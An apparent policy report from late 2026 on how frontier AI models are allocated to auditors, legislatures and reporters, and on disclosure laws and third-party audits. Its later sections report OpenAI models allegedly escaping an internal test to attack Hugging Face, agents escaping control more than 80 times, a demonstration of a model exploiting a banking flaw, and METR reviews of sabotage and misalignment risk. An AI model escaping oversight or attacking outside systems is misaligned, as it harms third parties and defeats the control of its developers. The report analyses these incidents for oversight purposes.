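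The argument for having an elected government decide who gets access is even weaker for people in other countries. The people who run a hospital in Lisbon generally can't vote in American elections, and their own government may have no say over which organizations are on an American partner list.

A government that chooses users also has a conflict of interest that a company usually lacks. Auditors, legislators and reporters investigate the president or ministers and the agencies they run. If those officials approve the users of a new model, they can decide whether their own investigators get it. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration approving the Republican National Committee before an election but not its Democratic counterpart. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the partner names that would show it have been withheld.

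Auditors can usually wait for a model's public release, but the June ban is more worrying for them because it removed a model that was already public. Any auditor or newspaper using Fable 5 on 12 June lost it for 18 days, along with everyone else. Nobody has suggested that officials were trying to hinder investigators, but an administration could use the same power to do so in the middle of an inquiry.

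Competition partly limits government control over access. The former White House AI adviser David Sacks warned that restricting American models would help China, and in July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. An audit office cut off from one supplier could turn to another or, if it had the chips and staff, run a downloadable model itself. But it might reasonably hesitate to share confidential contracts with a service based in China.

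The Center for American Progress wants Congress to pass a law allowing temporary restrictions, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to overrule them. Such a law would address much of the complaint about secrecy, and a company challenging an order like the one in June would know the grounds for it. The law would not by itself remove the conflict of interest over early access. The legislature or an independent body would also have to decide which oversight institutions qualify for that access, so that an audit office would not need permission from the ministries it audits.

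## Do auditors, legislatures, reporters and watchdogs get to use the strongest models?

Auditors and legislators mostly use ordinary commercial AI products, and the work they have documented involves reading, sorting and comparing text. This is relevant to deciding which oversight institutions should get early access to models. Some of the most detailed evidence of current use comes from Brazil.

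### Public audit offices

The Federal Court of Accounts (TCU), Brazil's national audit office, launched a chatbot for its staff, ChatTCU, in March 2023. By 2025, staff could choose among models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, which the court accessed through three commercial cloud services, according to TCU (2025). The choices included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the strongest models on sale that spring. Staff use ChatTCU to summarise case files, draft decisions and check financial reports, and a person reviews the results. TCU says the chatbot has handled more than 4.3 million messages, but this count doesn't measure whether audits have improved.

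*Alice360*, by Mendonça, Ramos and colleagues, describes a separate Brazilian tool that looks for inflated prices, something close to the hypothetical audit office's job. Each night, the system collects documents from the national procurement portal, and a language model extracts descriptions of what public bodies are buying. The system searches past purchases for similar items, and a language model checks that they are comparable. A statistical test then flags any price far outside the usual range. Each alert lists the purchases it is based on, and if the system finds fewer than three comparable purchases, it returns "inconclusive".

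Public bodies published purchases worth about 591 billion reais on the portal in the year to July 2024. Mendonça and colleagues estimate that the tool could monitor all of them and point auditors to the riskiest 133 billion reais' worth. In a pilot covering computing, medicines and fuel, auditors checked whether the purchases the tool had matched were comparable. Its precision was 94.1%, so about one in 17 of the purchases it treated as comparable was not. This figure measures the accuracy of the matching, not the share of alerts that were genuine cases of overcharging. The sample was small, and the designers left it to the next stage to measure how much the tool missed and how much money it saved.

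An earlier tool, Alice, checks tenders every day before the government spends the money. According to TCU, the court's auditors told South African visitors about two main difficulties with it: public bodies use many names for the same item, and the court had to negotiate with ministries for access to their databases. A stronger model could help with the inconsistent names.

Other audit offices are more cautious. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending for Congress. In March 2026, it was using AI to search audit findings, group public comments by theme and extract tables from documents, but its general AI tool for staff was still a prototype, according to its list of AI uses. GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026), published in August, rates its progress as "foundational" or "developing" in every area. Britain's National Audit Office plans to roll out Microsoft's Copilot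 assistant in 2026–27 and expects AI to become a routine part of its work only in the 2030s, according to *The NAO’s AI Strategy* (2026).

The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) says it limits the use of public chatbots and planned a trial of Copilot. A research institute at Sofia University provided the Bulgarian National Audit Office with an AI assistant for checking procurement, which was still in training when the office announced it in *The BNAO Introduces Artificial Intelligence in Public Procurement Audits*.

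Inspectors general do similar work from inside the executive branch. *CGU-Insight* describes a tool that Brazil's Comptroller General, which has a comparable role, built for internal auditors using OpenAI's GPT models through Microsoft's cloud. In the United States, being inside the executive branch can restrict the choice of supplier. In February 2026, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). Read literally, the order covered inspectors general as well as the officials they investigate. GAO was safer because it belongs to Congress, and its leaders had told staff a year earlier that executive orders did not bind them.

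### Legislatures

The US House of Representatives bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025, and staff were using roughly half of them by August 2026, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). Staff in both chambers may also use ChatGPT and Gemini, and House staff may use Claude. In a memo published in 404 Media's *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot*, the Senate promised each employee a free licence for either ChatGPT or Gemini.

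Much of the work is routine, such as sorting constituents' letters and drafting speeches. One press secretary said AI saved her three or four hours a week. Some of the work is closer to oversight. One subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write the questions. These are staff members' own accounts and don't show whether AI improved the hearing.

House rules forbid staff from giving a chatbot constituents' personal information or letting it finalise legislation. Most of the staff The Washington Post interviewed did not know the rules, and nobody could name a case of enforcement. One aide pasted a chatbot's reply, including its time stamp, into the public summary of an amendment to a defence bill.

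In April 2026, Politico reported that at least three congressional committees had approached Anthropic about Mythos. According to the Reuters summary by Rajan (2026), *Federal agencies skirt Trump’s Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model*, committee staff had "held or requested briefings" about what the model could do. The testing that Politico reported was by the Commerce Department's AI centre, not by Congress.

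Later that month, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave a classified briefing to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). In May, Anthropic's executives demonstrated Mythos live to the committee's members, according to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026). The members asked about federal agencies' access to the model.

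The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, later described a demonstration in which Anthropic told Mythos to find a flaw in a banking system and withdraw money. The model did so, then repaired the flaw. "It's scary," he said, quoted in The News International's *'It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (2026). The demonstration taught members something about the danger, but Anthropic chose the task and ran the model, so it was a poor substitute for letting the committee's own staff use the model.

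### Reporters, courts and campaign groups

News organisations, courts and charities can buy generally available models much like other customers. They could also apply for a restricted model to defend their own networks, but the restricted programmes don't cover reading leaked files or court evidence.

Investigative reporters can use AI to read large leaks, which can contain more documents than a newsroom could read in years. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) has held a webinar on this, with examples ranging from the Panama Papers to the Epstein files. For many investigations, though, getting the documents is harder than reading them. One person could read the 60 pages that Protect Democracy requested about the White House's review of AI models in an afternoon, but the government released none of them.

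Courts can order the parties in a case to hand over evidence, and a model can then help judges and their staff work through it. Campaign groups and newspapers are in a weaker position because they usually have to rely on freedom of information laws, leaks or other people's lawsuits.

### How an AI review of veterans' contracts failed

In 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, used AI to look for contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel. The job resembled an audit office's, though it was not independent oversight because the VA is part of the executive. Reporters at the investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained the code and worked out what had gone wrong.

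Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in government or healthcare, finished the first version of DOGE's AI tool for Veterans Affairs (VA) contracts on his second day, according to *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool To ‘Munch’ Veterans Affairs Contracts*, Talking Points Memo's reprint of a ProPublica article. GIJN recounts that the tool labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", meaning the VA could do without them. The tool made several kinds of error.

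| What went wrong | Cause | Would a stronger model have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The tool valued more than 1,000 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000 | Outdated, cheap models misread the documents | Probably, but looking up the values in spending records would have been safer |
| It missed most of the text in long contracts | The code passed on only the first 10,000 characters | No, because a model can't read text it never receives |
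| It marked internet service as unnecessary | Lavingia told it to cut anything not "directly supporting patient care" | Perhaps, but someone who knew hospitals still had to define what was essential |
| VA staff could not see who made the final decisions | Lavingia passed the list to others, in a process staff found opaque | No |

The source for the first error is Truthout's *How DOGE Created an Error-Prone AI Program to Tear Up Veterans Affairs*, another reprint of ProPublica's work, and the source for the second is The Independent's *DOGE used flawed AI tool to ‘munch’ Veteran Affairs contracts, report claims*. Ten thousand characters is about 2,500 tokens, or a twentieth of the average contract in the invented case.

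The VA replied that its employees reviewed each decision several times, and Lavingia said no contract ended "without human review". Careful reviewers could have caught many of the errors, so it is unclear how many of the roughly 600 contracts the VA cancelled were on the list by mistake, or how much the list influenced the decisions. According to ProPublica, Lavingia said he would "never recommend someone run my code and do what it says".

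The Brazilian price checker has safeguards that this tool lacked. It compares each purchase with other real purchases, lists them so that an auditor can check the comparison, and gives no verdict when it has too little information. These are design choices, and Lavingia could have made them with the models he had.

### Barriers to using the models

Eligibility rules for restricted models favour cybersecurity, and in April most organisations with Mythos were using it to look for weaknesses in their own systems, according to Axios. Public bodies could have trouble obtaining and using it even for that purpose. In June, technology leaders at federal agencies said they had no clear direction from the White House on how to do either (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*).

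Price is a smaller obstacle than it first appears, because an office can use its most expensive method on only some documents. The hypothetical audit office could cut the cost of its job from $800,000 to about $32,000 by having the model read everything once and then reread only the most suspicious 2% fifty times. But this could miss companies that rig bids together, because their documents may look innocent one at a time. Brazil's price checker also lets each regional audit court choose which purchases to examine and pay for its own use of the model.

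Usage rules can hinder criticism, which is a large part of oversight. The House's version of Copilot will not criticise parties, politicians or political groups. This prevents staff from using a publicly funded tool to write attack adverts, but it could also hinder a committee that wants help drafting a critical report on a cabinet secretary. Staff could still write the criticism themselves or use another approved chatbot.

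The House's own ban on entering constituents' information also has a drawback. Letters from people waiting for a pension or a passport can be good evidence that an agency is failing, but someone has to remove the personal details before a chatbot can look for patterns in them.

Auditors also handle confidential material, so they need to know where it goes. The first version of ChatTCU sent questions directly to OpenAI with no guarantee of secrecy. Four months later, the court moved to Microsoft's cloud, where the contract guaranteed secrecy. GAO plans to include standard terms protecting its data in all its contracts for AI tools. The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* pointed out that approval of a chatbot left open what congressional staff who work with secrets could type into it.

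A legislature can end up with old models even when a company sells its newest ones to everybody, because companies release better models while security checks are under way. Wilson (2026), who trains congressional staff to use AI, told the House in written testimony that its reviews were too slow to keep up with the technology.

Wilson also said that staff at every training session felt behind and were unsure what the rules allowed. The House's AI centre had no dedicated staff or funding when she testified in March. By July, it had technical experts to mentor staff who wanted to build their own tools, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Subcommittee on Modernization & Innovation Announces Launch of House AI Innovators Pipeline* (2026). Lack of skill may help explain the thousands of unused Copilot licences, though some staff prefer other chatbots.

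### When agencies withhold their records

GAO has a legal right to federal agencies' records, but agencies do not always respect it. In May 2026, GAO's leaders told staff about "significant access issues" since Trump's return to office, according to NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* (2026). They named the White House budget office, the departments of Commerce, Education and Housing, and the Small Business Administration as particularly uncooperative. Some agencies ignored emails, and others refused because the request had come from a committee's senior Democrat rather than its chair.

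One GAO study examined whether the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could still do its legally required work while the administration was dismissing much of its staff. The bureau refused to cooperate for much of 2025, so the auditors relied on court filings, official notices and press releases. A frontier model could have helped them read those faster, but it would not have given them any information about the bureau that wasn't already public.

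GAO ran into the same problem when it asked the White House and 25 agencies about DOGE's staff. Nine agencies sent detailed information on about 60 people and ten sent nothing, according to NOTUS's *Congress’ Watchdog Is Still Struggling to Get Answers on DOGE*. The White House answered some questions but supplied no documents. GAO identified nearly 150 other people from court filings and other public information. A good model might have found more names, but it could not have told GAO which of them had completed ethics training if the only proof was in a White House file.

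When GAO does get the records, the analysis can be simple. DOGE claimed to have saved $1.76 billion by ending a military health contract. Defense News' *DOGE said it saved $1.7 billion by terminating a military health IT* (2026) reports that GAO checked contract documents and procurement data and found that the government had not ended the contract, reduced it or taken back any of the money. A model that had read only DOGE's website would have had little basis for disputing the claim.

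GAO's general counsel, Edda Emmanuelli Perez, told NOTUS that the office was getting what it needed "for most of our work". GAO does not count how many of its audits run into obstruction, so it's hard to judge how widespread the problem is. The problem also arose under President Joe Biden, when the Education Department delayed giving GAO information until members of Congress intervened. No AI system could have obtained that information for the auditors. Once GAO had it, the office exposed errors that had led to 432,000 fewer people applying for student aid.

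GAO accepts this limit in its own strategy, which says AI "cannot replace first-hand evidence" from site visits and interviews. The problem could also affect any audit of how the government allocates AI models, because the Commerce Department is on GAO's list of uncooperative agencies. The department took Fable 5 away from the public in June, and its AI centre tests new models.

### Who pays, and who chooses the recipients

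Subsidies from AI companies could help oversight bodies that have little money, but the largest subsidies described so far are for cybersecurity. Public institutions have also found ways to share AI tools without an AI company choosing who gets them.

| Programme | What it gives | To whom | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Daybreak credits | Subsidised security tools, training and support | Utilities, state and local governments, small banks, non-profits and others | OpenAI |
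| Anthropic's open-source fund | Credits for using its models | Projects that secure open-source software | Anthropic |
| Senate licences | ChatGPT or Gemini | Every Senate employee | The Senate's administrators |
| ChatTCU's source code | Software, but not the models it runs on | Public bodies whose head asks in writing | Brazil's audit court |

A city auditor might qualify for Daybreak as a local government body, and a charity that monitors public spending might qualify as a non-profit. The programme would help them protect their files from hackers, which is valuable if the files name whistleblowers, but it was not set up to help them analyse those files. The companies' academic schemes would be more suitable for a university researcher who studies procurement than for an auditor who investigates it.

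The Brazilian court has shared its code with more than 160 public bodies, including audit institutions in Chile, Honduras and Mongolia. Each recipient still depends on AI companies for the models, but sharing the code spares a small office much of the cost of building a secure tool. Because ChatTCU works with several companies' models, an office that loses one supplier could switch to another.

### Would a restricted model add much?

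Generally available models are probably good enough for most of the work described here. The work should rarely trigger their safeguards, and audit offices have other problems to solve before model strength becomes the main one. But auditors who have never used a stronger model can't report what it would have found, which weakens this evidence. An audit office could test this by running both kinds of model on old bid-rigging cases and comparing how many cases each detects and how many honest suppliers each wrongly flags.

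Restricted models would be more useful for auditing the government's computer security. An auditor who wants to know whether criminals could break into a tax ministry's systems needs the abilities that a public model's safeguards block. Anthropic might admit an audit office to its tier for teams that simulate attacks if the office employs such specialists and has permission to test the ministry's systems.

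Oversight bodies may also need the same tools as the people they oversee. The House adopted AI quickly partly because the executive branch was doing so, and one person familiar with the House's operations told The Washington Post that Congress could not conduct oversight effectively if it fell behind. If a ministry used an unreleased model to choose contractors, its auditors would have trouble reproducing the choice with a weaker model.

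Legislators deciding how to regulate a restricted model have a similar need. Specialist evaluators can test it for them, but a few committee staff with supervised access could try tasks the company had not chosen. After watching Mythos empty a bank account, the staff could have asked it to break into a properly defended system.

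## What must companies disclose by law?

Legislators can find out what a company is doing with a frontier model by requiring the company to disclose it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union (EU) have passed laws that require developers to disclose how they handle severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. None of these laws appears to require a company to explain whom it serves first or how it divides a model among uses.

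### The four laws

California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses much of the same wording. The EU's AI Act covers far more than frontier models but includes duties for general-purpose ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that spells out these duties in more detail.

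| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue | The same, if the model has a link to New York | Developers of general-purpose models, with heavier duties usually starting at 10²⁵ calculations |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a transparency report with each new model | The same | A summary of the training data |
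| What they must tell officials | Risks from internal use, every three months; serious incidents | The same, plus registration every two years | Technical details on request. For the riskiest models, also serious incidents, a safety framework and a report on each model |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone could soon die or suffer serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergency | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
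| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Independent audit | None | None | None, though the Code calls for outside testing of the riskiest models, with exceptions |

Illinois's SB 315 resembles the other two state laws and also takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Its main addition is an annual independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028. No state had required that before, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

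The American fines are small for companies of this size. OpenAI planned to spend $1 million on compute roughly every 11 minutes in 2026. The EU's maximum fine is a more serious deterrent, since a company with $30 billion in annual revenue could owe $900 million.

### How close the laws come to allocation

SB 53 comes closest to requiring companies to disclose their deployment priorities. Its transparency report must include a new model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. The duty begins when the developer makes the model available to a third party, so it covers restricted releases. A rule that only vetted cybersecurity teams may use a model would probably count as a general restriction. But the developer would not have to name the teams, explain how it ranked them or mention anyone it turned away. New York's law follows the same approach.

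The company in the invented case could therefore give the last place to the bank, report that its model is for cybersecurity and open to selected partners, and stay within the law.

The EU asks developers to disclose more, but most of it isn't made public. A developer must keep technical documentation that covers a model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy and how it is distributed. The EU's AI Office can ask to see this documentation. Companies that sign the Code also agree to describe the past and expected uses of their riskiest models, including any use in developing other models. An official could learn from such a description that a model was helping to build its successor, but not why the developer put a bank ahead of an audit office. The audit office would normally have no right to read the description.

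Illinois's auditors will probably have nothing to check on this point either, unless a company writes down an allocation rule for them to test.

Legislators wrote these laws to prevent disasters, which explains why they don't address who gets access to a model first. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Giving a bank access before an audit office falls far outside that definition.

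SB 53 also sets up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud platform for AI research, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. If California builds it, the state will have its own chips to share. That could help a university team that studies procurement, but it would not give anyone access to a company's unreleased model.

### Models that stay inside the company

Disclosure duties are weaker before a company releases a model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes three ways internal deployment can fall outside them.

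It is sometimes unclear whether the laws apply. California and New York expect a company to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" in-house, but neither law defines the word. It could refer to how many employees use the model, how long they use it or how much the company relies on the results. The EU's law covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, which probably includes most internal deployment, though this reading was still untested when Kwon and Casper wrote. The law exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption should not cover a company that uses AI to speed up work on its own commercial models.

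Timing is also a problem because an internal model can change daily when no customers depend on a stable version. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be much more capable, but the company decides for itself whether any one change was big enough to disclose. The quarterly summaries are too infrequent to catch such changes, and SB 53 lets a company propose a different reasonable schedule. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before most outsiders got it, and a stage of that length could begin and end between two summaries.

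The third difficulty is that regulators have little evidence of their own. They can learn about a released model from user complaints, researchers' tests and news reports, but an internal model produces almost none of these. The quarterly documents summarise the company's risk assessments without the underlying data, and neither state has an independent way to check them. SB 53 also exempts the documents from public-records requests, so a newspaper can't obtain them that way. EU officials get a detailed report only when a company puts a model on the market. Until then, they mainly see a general description of the company's safety processes.

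Employees could fill some of these gaps, but SB 53 protects only whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It would not protect someone on the partnerships team who saw the company pass over an audit office.

Kwon and Casper described the laws as of January 2026, and their main findings still seem to hold. New York has since opened its register of large developers, which will show officials which companies to watch but not which models those companies run internally. The European Commission can now impose fines, but it can see no more of companies' internal models than before. The most important change is in Illinois, where an independent auditor could check a company's account of how it uses its models internally, although those audits are more than a year away.

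A quarterly summary cannot warn officials about an incident that the company itself has missed, as may have happened in July. OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it found out days later from Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with little beyond public material and redacted messages. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit.

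One remedy Kwon and Casper consider is a law that would apply once a company had used a set amount of computing power to run a model internally. The company would have to measure its internal use to know when it reached the limit. Regulators could then ask for the measurements, which would also give them some information about how the company allocates its computing power. But computing power is a poor guide to danger, since a lot of harmless work can use as much of it as a little dangerous work.

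### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

SB 53 lets large developers choose most of their own safety rules but requires them to follow the rules they choose. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking this requirement.

OpenAI made the promise at issue in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May to meet its legal obligations. The framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI systems. OpenAI committed to assess every new model for all four and give it a tier from one to three for each. The tier determines which safeguards the company must use.

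Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tiers for any major release since then. These releases were a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had published assessments under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra that policy's highest rating for hacking ability. But the older policy does not assess loss of control, according to the Midas Project. The attack on Hugging Face had drawn attention to that risk two months earlier.

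OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. It said its approach was still based on the Preparedness Framework, and that the newer document explained how its practices fitted specific legal requirements. This does not explain why the tiers were missing.

OpenAI could argue that it assigned the tiers and kept them private. SB 53 makes this defence difficult because it requires large developers to summarise, in their transparency reports, the results of the catastrophic-risk assessments they make under their frameworks. The complaint looks strongest on loss of control, which the law includes in its definition of catastrophic risk, and weakest on manipulation, which the definition does not mention.

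The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February, saying OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without the safeguards its policy required for models with high hacking ability. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that had sponsored SB 53, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

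That exchange points to a weakness in the law. SB 53 may encourage companies to write vague rules in the documents it makes binding, because critics can easily prove a violation of a precise rule but a company can argue about what a vague one meant.

Only California's attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties. Attorney General Rob Bonta was already investigating the Hugging Face attack when the September complaint appeared. Later that month he served OpenAI with a subpoena, and his office was also monitoring the industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

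Bonta sued OpenAI on 15 November, alleging that the company misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its internal policies. The first page of the lawsuit cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws rather than SB 53. There seems to be no public record of California penalising OpenAI over the missing tiers.

Private groups have to rely on other laws as well. In November, four non-profits sued five AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, for unfair competition after a series of incidents with escaped AI agents. They are seeking a court order rather than damages, according to their filing, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

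SB 53 could in principle make a company's promises about allocating compute or access enforceable too. If the law had existed in 2023 and OpenAI had put its 20% compute pledge in its framework, the attorney general could have asked how much compute the safety researchers received and what total the 20% referred to. A company could also promise in its framework to reserve some places in each restricted release for audit offices. But a court might decide that such a promise had too little to do with catastrophic risk to be binding. The company could also drop the promise, provided it published the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

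### What a share offering adds

When Anthropic offered shares to the public, it took on disclosure duties that protect investors. It filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November.

Anthropic tells investors on the cover of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that its governance is "novel", and restates its directors' duty to balance profit against public benefit. Anyone who buys the shares has therefore had notice that the board may sometimes put profit second. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's majority on the board is less secure than it sounds. The Associated Press reports that the Trust's nominee for seventh director, who may have the deciding vote, needs the consent of a committee the founders will probably control.

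The amendment gave investors much firmer figures on compute. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Google's cloud accounts for $121.3 billion of that. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, despite revenue of almost $17 billion. It blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which cost significantly more than compute under its long-term contracts. This gives some support to companies that say they are short of chips. It also suggests that a programme for public auditors would be cheaper if a company planned for it years ahead.

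The commitments do not show who will use the chips. Anthropic also groups its customers by how much they spend. More than 11,900 had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 had each spent more than $10 million. These figures help an investor judge how much the company depends on its biggest customers, but they do not show how many customers were hospitals or audit offices.

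Anthropic's S-1 gave investors some information about internal deployment, which SB 53 lets companies report to the state in confidence. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. In the amendment, the company added that it may "imminently" reach the point at which its safety policy considers AI to have dramatically accelerated progress. Mowshowitz reads the October version as saying that Anthropic plans to have AI build better AI and expects to fall behind its rivals if this fails. If he is right, the company has a much stronger reason to use its chips for its own research than to serve outside users who bring in little revenue. He also thinks Anthropic played down both the dangers of AI and its willingness to pay for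 safety in order to sound like a normal company.

A false statement in a registration statement carries more legal risk than the same statement in a blog post. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue if the document was wrong about an important fact, or omitted one that investors needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove the company intended to deceive them, and usually don't have to show they read the document. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can be liable too, unless they investigated with reasonable care. Section 11 applies to the final version, so it covers wording from the 2 November text only where Anthropic kept it.

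Investors who sue over a misleading company blog post must normally prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and that the falsehood caused their loss. A state can sue over deceptive claims, as California has, and SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But a misleading post about which applicants a company favours might well break none of these rules.

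The sums at stake are also much larger. Anthropic's offering raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and section 11 lets buyers recover losses up to the offering price. If the shares became worthless, recoverable losses would be tens of thousands of times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation. But buyers can claim only what they have lost, and the shares opened at $111.50 on the first day, above the offering price of $83.

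Even so, these rules would do little for the hypothetical audit office. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share offerings, does not vouch for what companies file. Investors can sue only over facts that matter to a reasonable investor, and the office's $800,000 job would be about 0.005% of Anthropic's revenue for one quarter. Companies also choose cautious words. Anthropic's statement that "we strive to help bring humanity safely" into an era of transformative AI would be very hard to prove false, because it describes only an effort.

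Anthropic must now publish regular financial reports, as Google's parent company has done for years. Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told the Associated Press that he expects to learn a lot more from listed AI companies, partly because investors ask questions and companies want their trust. Investors may well ask why Anthropic has promised $121.3 billion to Google, which owns part of Anthropic, but they have much less reason to ask which public bodies the company turned away.

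## What can outside auditors establish?

An outside accounting firm must check a listed company's annual accounts, so investors don't have to rely on Anthropic's word for its revenue. But nobody is responsible for checking how the company treats applicants for its restricted models. A third-party audit, in which an outside body examines a company's claims using non-public information, could in principle do this. Auditors of AI companies have so far mostly tested claims about safety, but their experience gives some idea of how an audit of deployment priorities would work.

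### From scope to publication

An audit starts by defining which claims the auditor will test, about which models and as of what date. The company then provides evidence. In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR also had its own measurements of the model's abilities. The evidence for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) included internal documents and interviews with staff.

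An auditor may agree with a company's conclusion but find the company's evidence for it inadequate, so the verdict alone can leave out much of what the audit found. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about the model, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed only because other evidence, including its own tests, suggested that the model could not do such research.

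Before publication, the company usually checks the auditor's draft for mistakes and confidential information. This is fair to the company but gives it a chance to soften the criticism. After the May review, METR published both its original text and a version updated to reflect changes Anthropic planned to make, so readers could compare the two.

### Four levels of assurance

Suppose an auditor checks a company's claim that only vetted users can get its model to write hacking tools. How much anyone can conclude from the audit depends on what the auditor had to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make this clear.

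At the first level, AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly examines one system. The auditor could test whether the model refuses unvetted users and read the company's description of its vetting. If that description was accurate, the auditor could conclude that this model behaved as claimed during the tests.

At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company. It might read the vetting files and ask the staff who handle them whether a colleague can switch off the safeguards for a favoured customer. It could then judge how well the company controls access, as well as how one model behaves.

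An AAL-3 auditor would assume even less and cover the full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks. It could say with some confidence whether the claim held throughout the company, including for models that only employees use, though a company determined to deceive the auditor might still succeed.

The auditor could rule out deception serious enough to change the result, such as an undisclosed second set of vetting files, only at AAL-4.

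Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they judged that AAL-1 reflected the best current practice and that the top two levels were not yet feasible. Auditors therefore cannot yet rule out that a company is lying skilfully. Financial auditors have a similar problem with managers who forge documents, but their work is still useful because forgery is risky and usually needs several people to keep quiet.

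### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called its own review "relatively lightweight". By the standards of Brundage and colleagues, the review probably rates AAL-1 or below. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

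METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less weight to the company's safeguards and to how it had trained the models to behave. Agreement on these grounds could soon end, because the next model may be more capable. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk.

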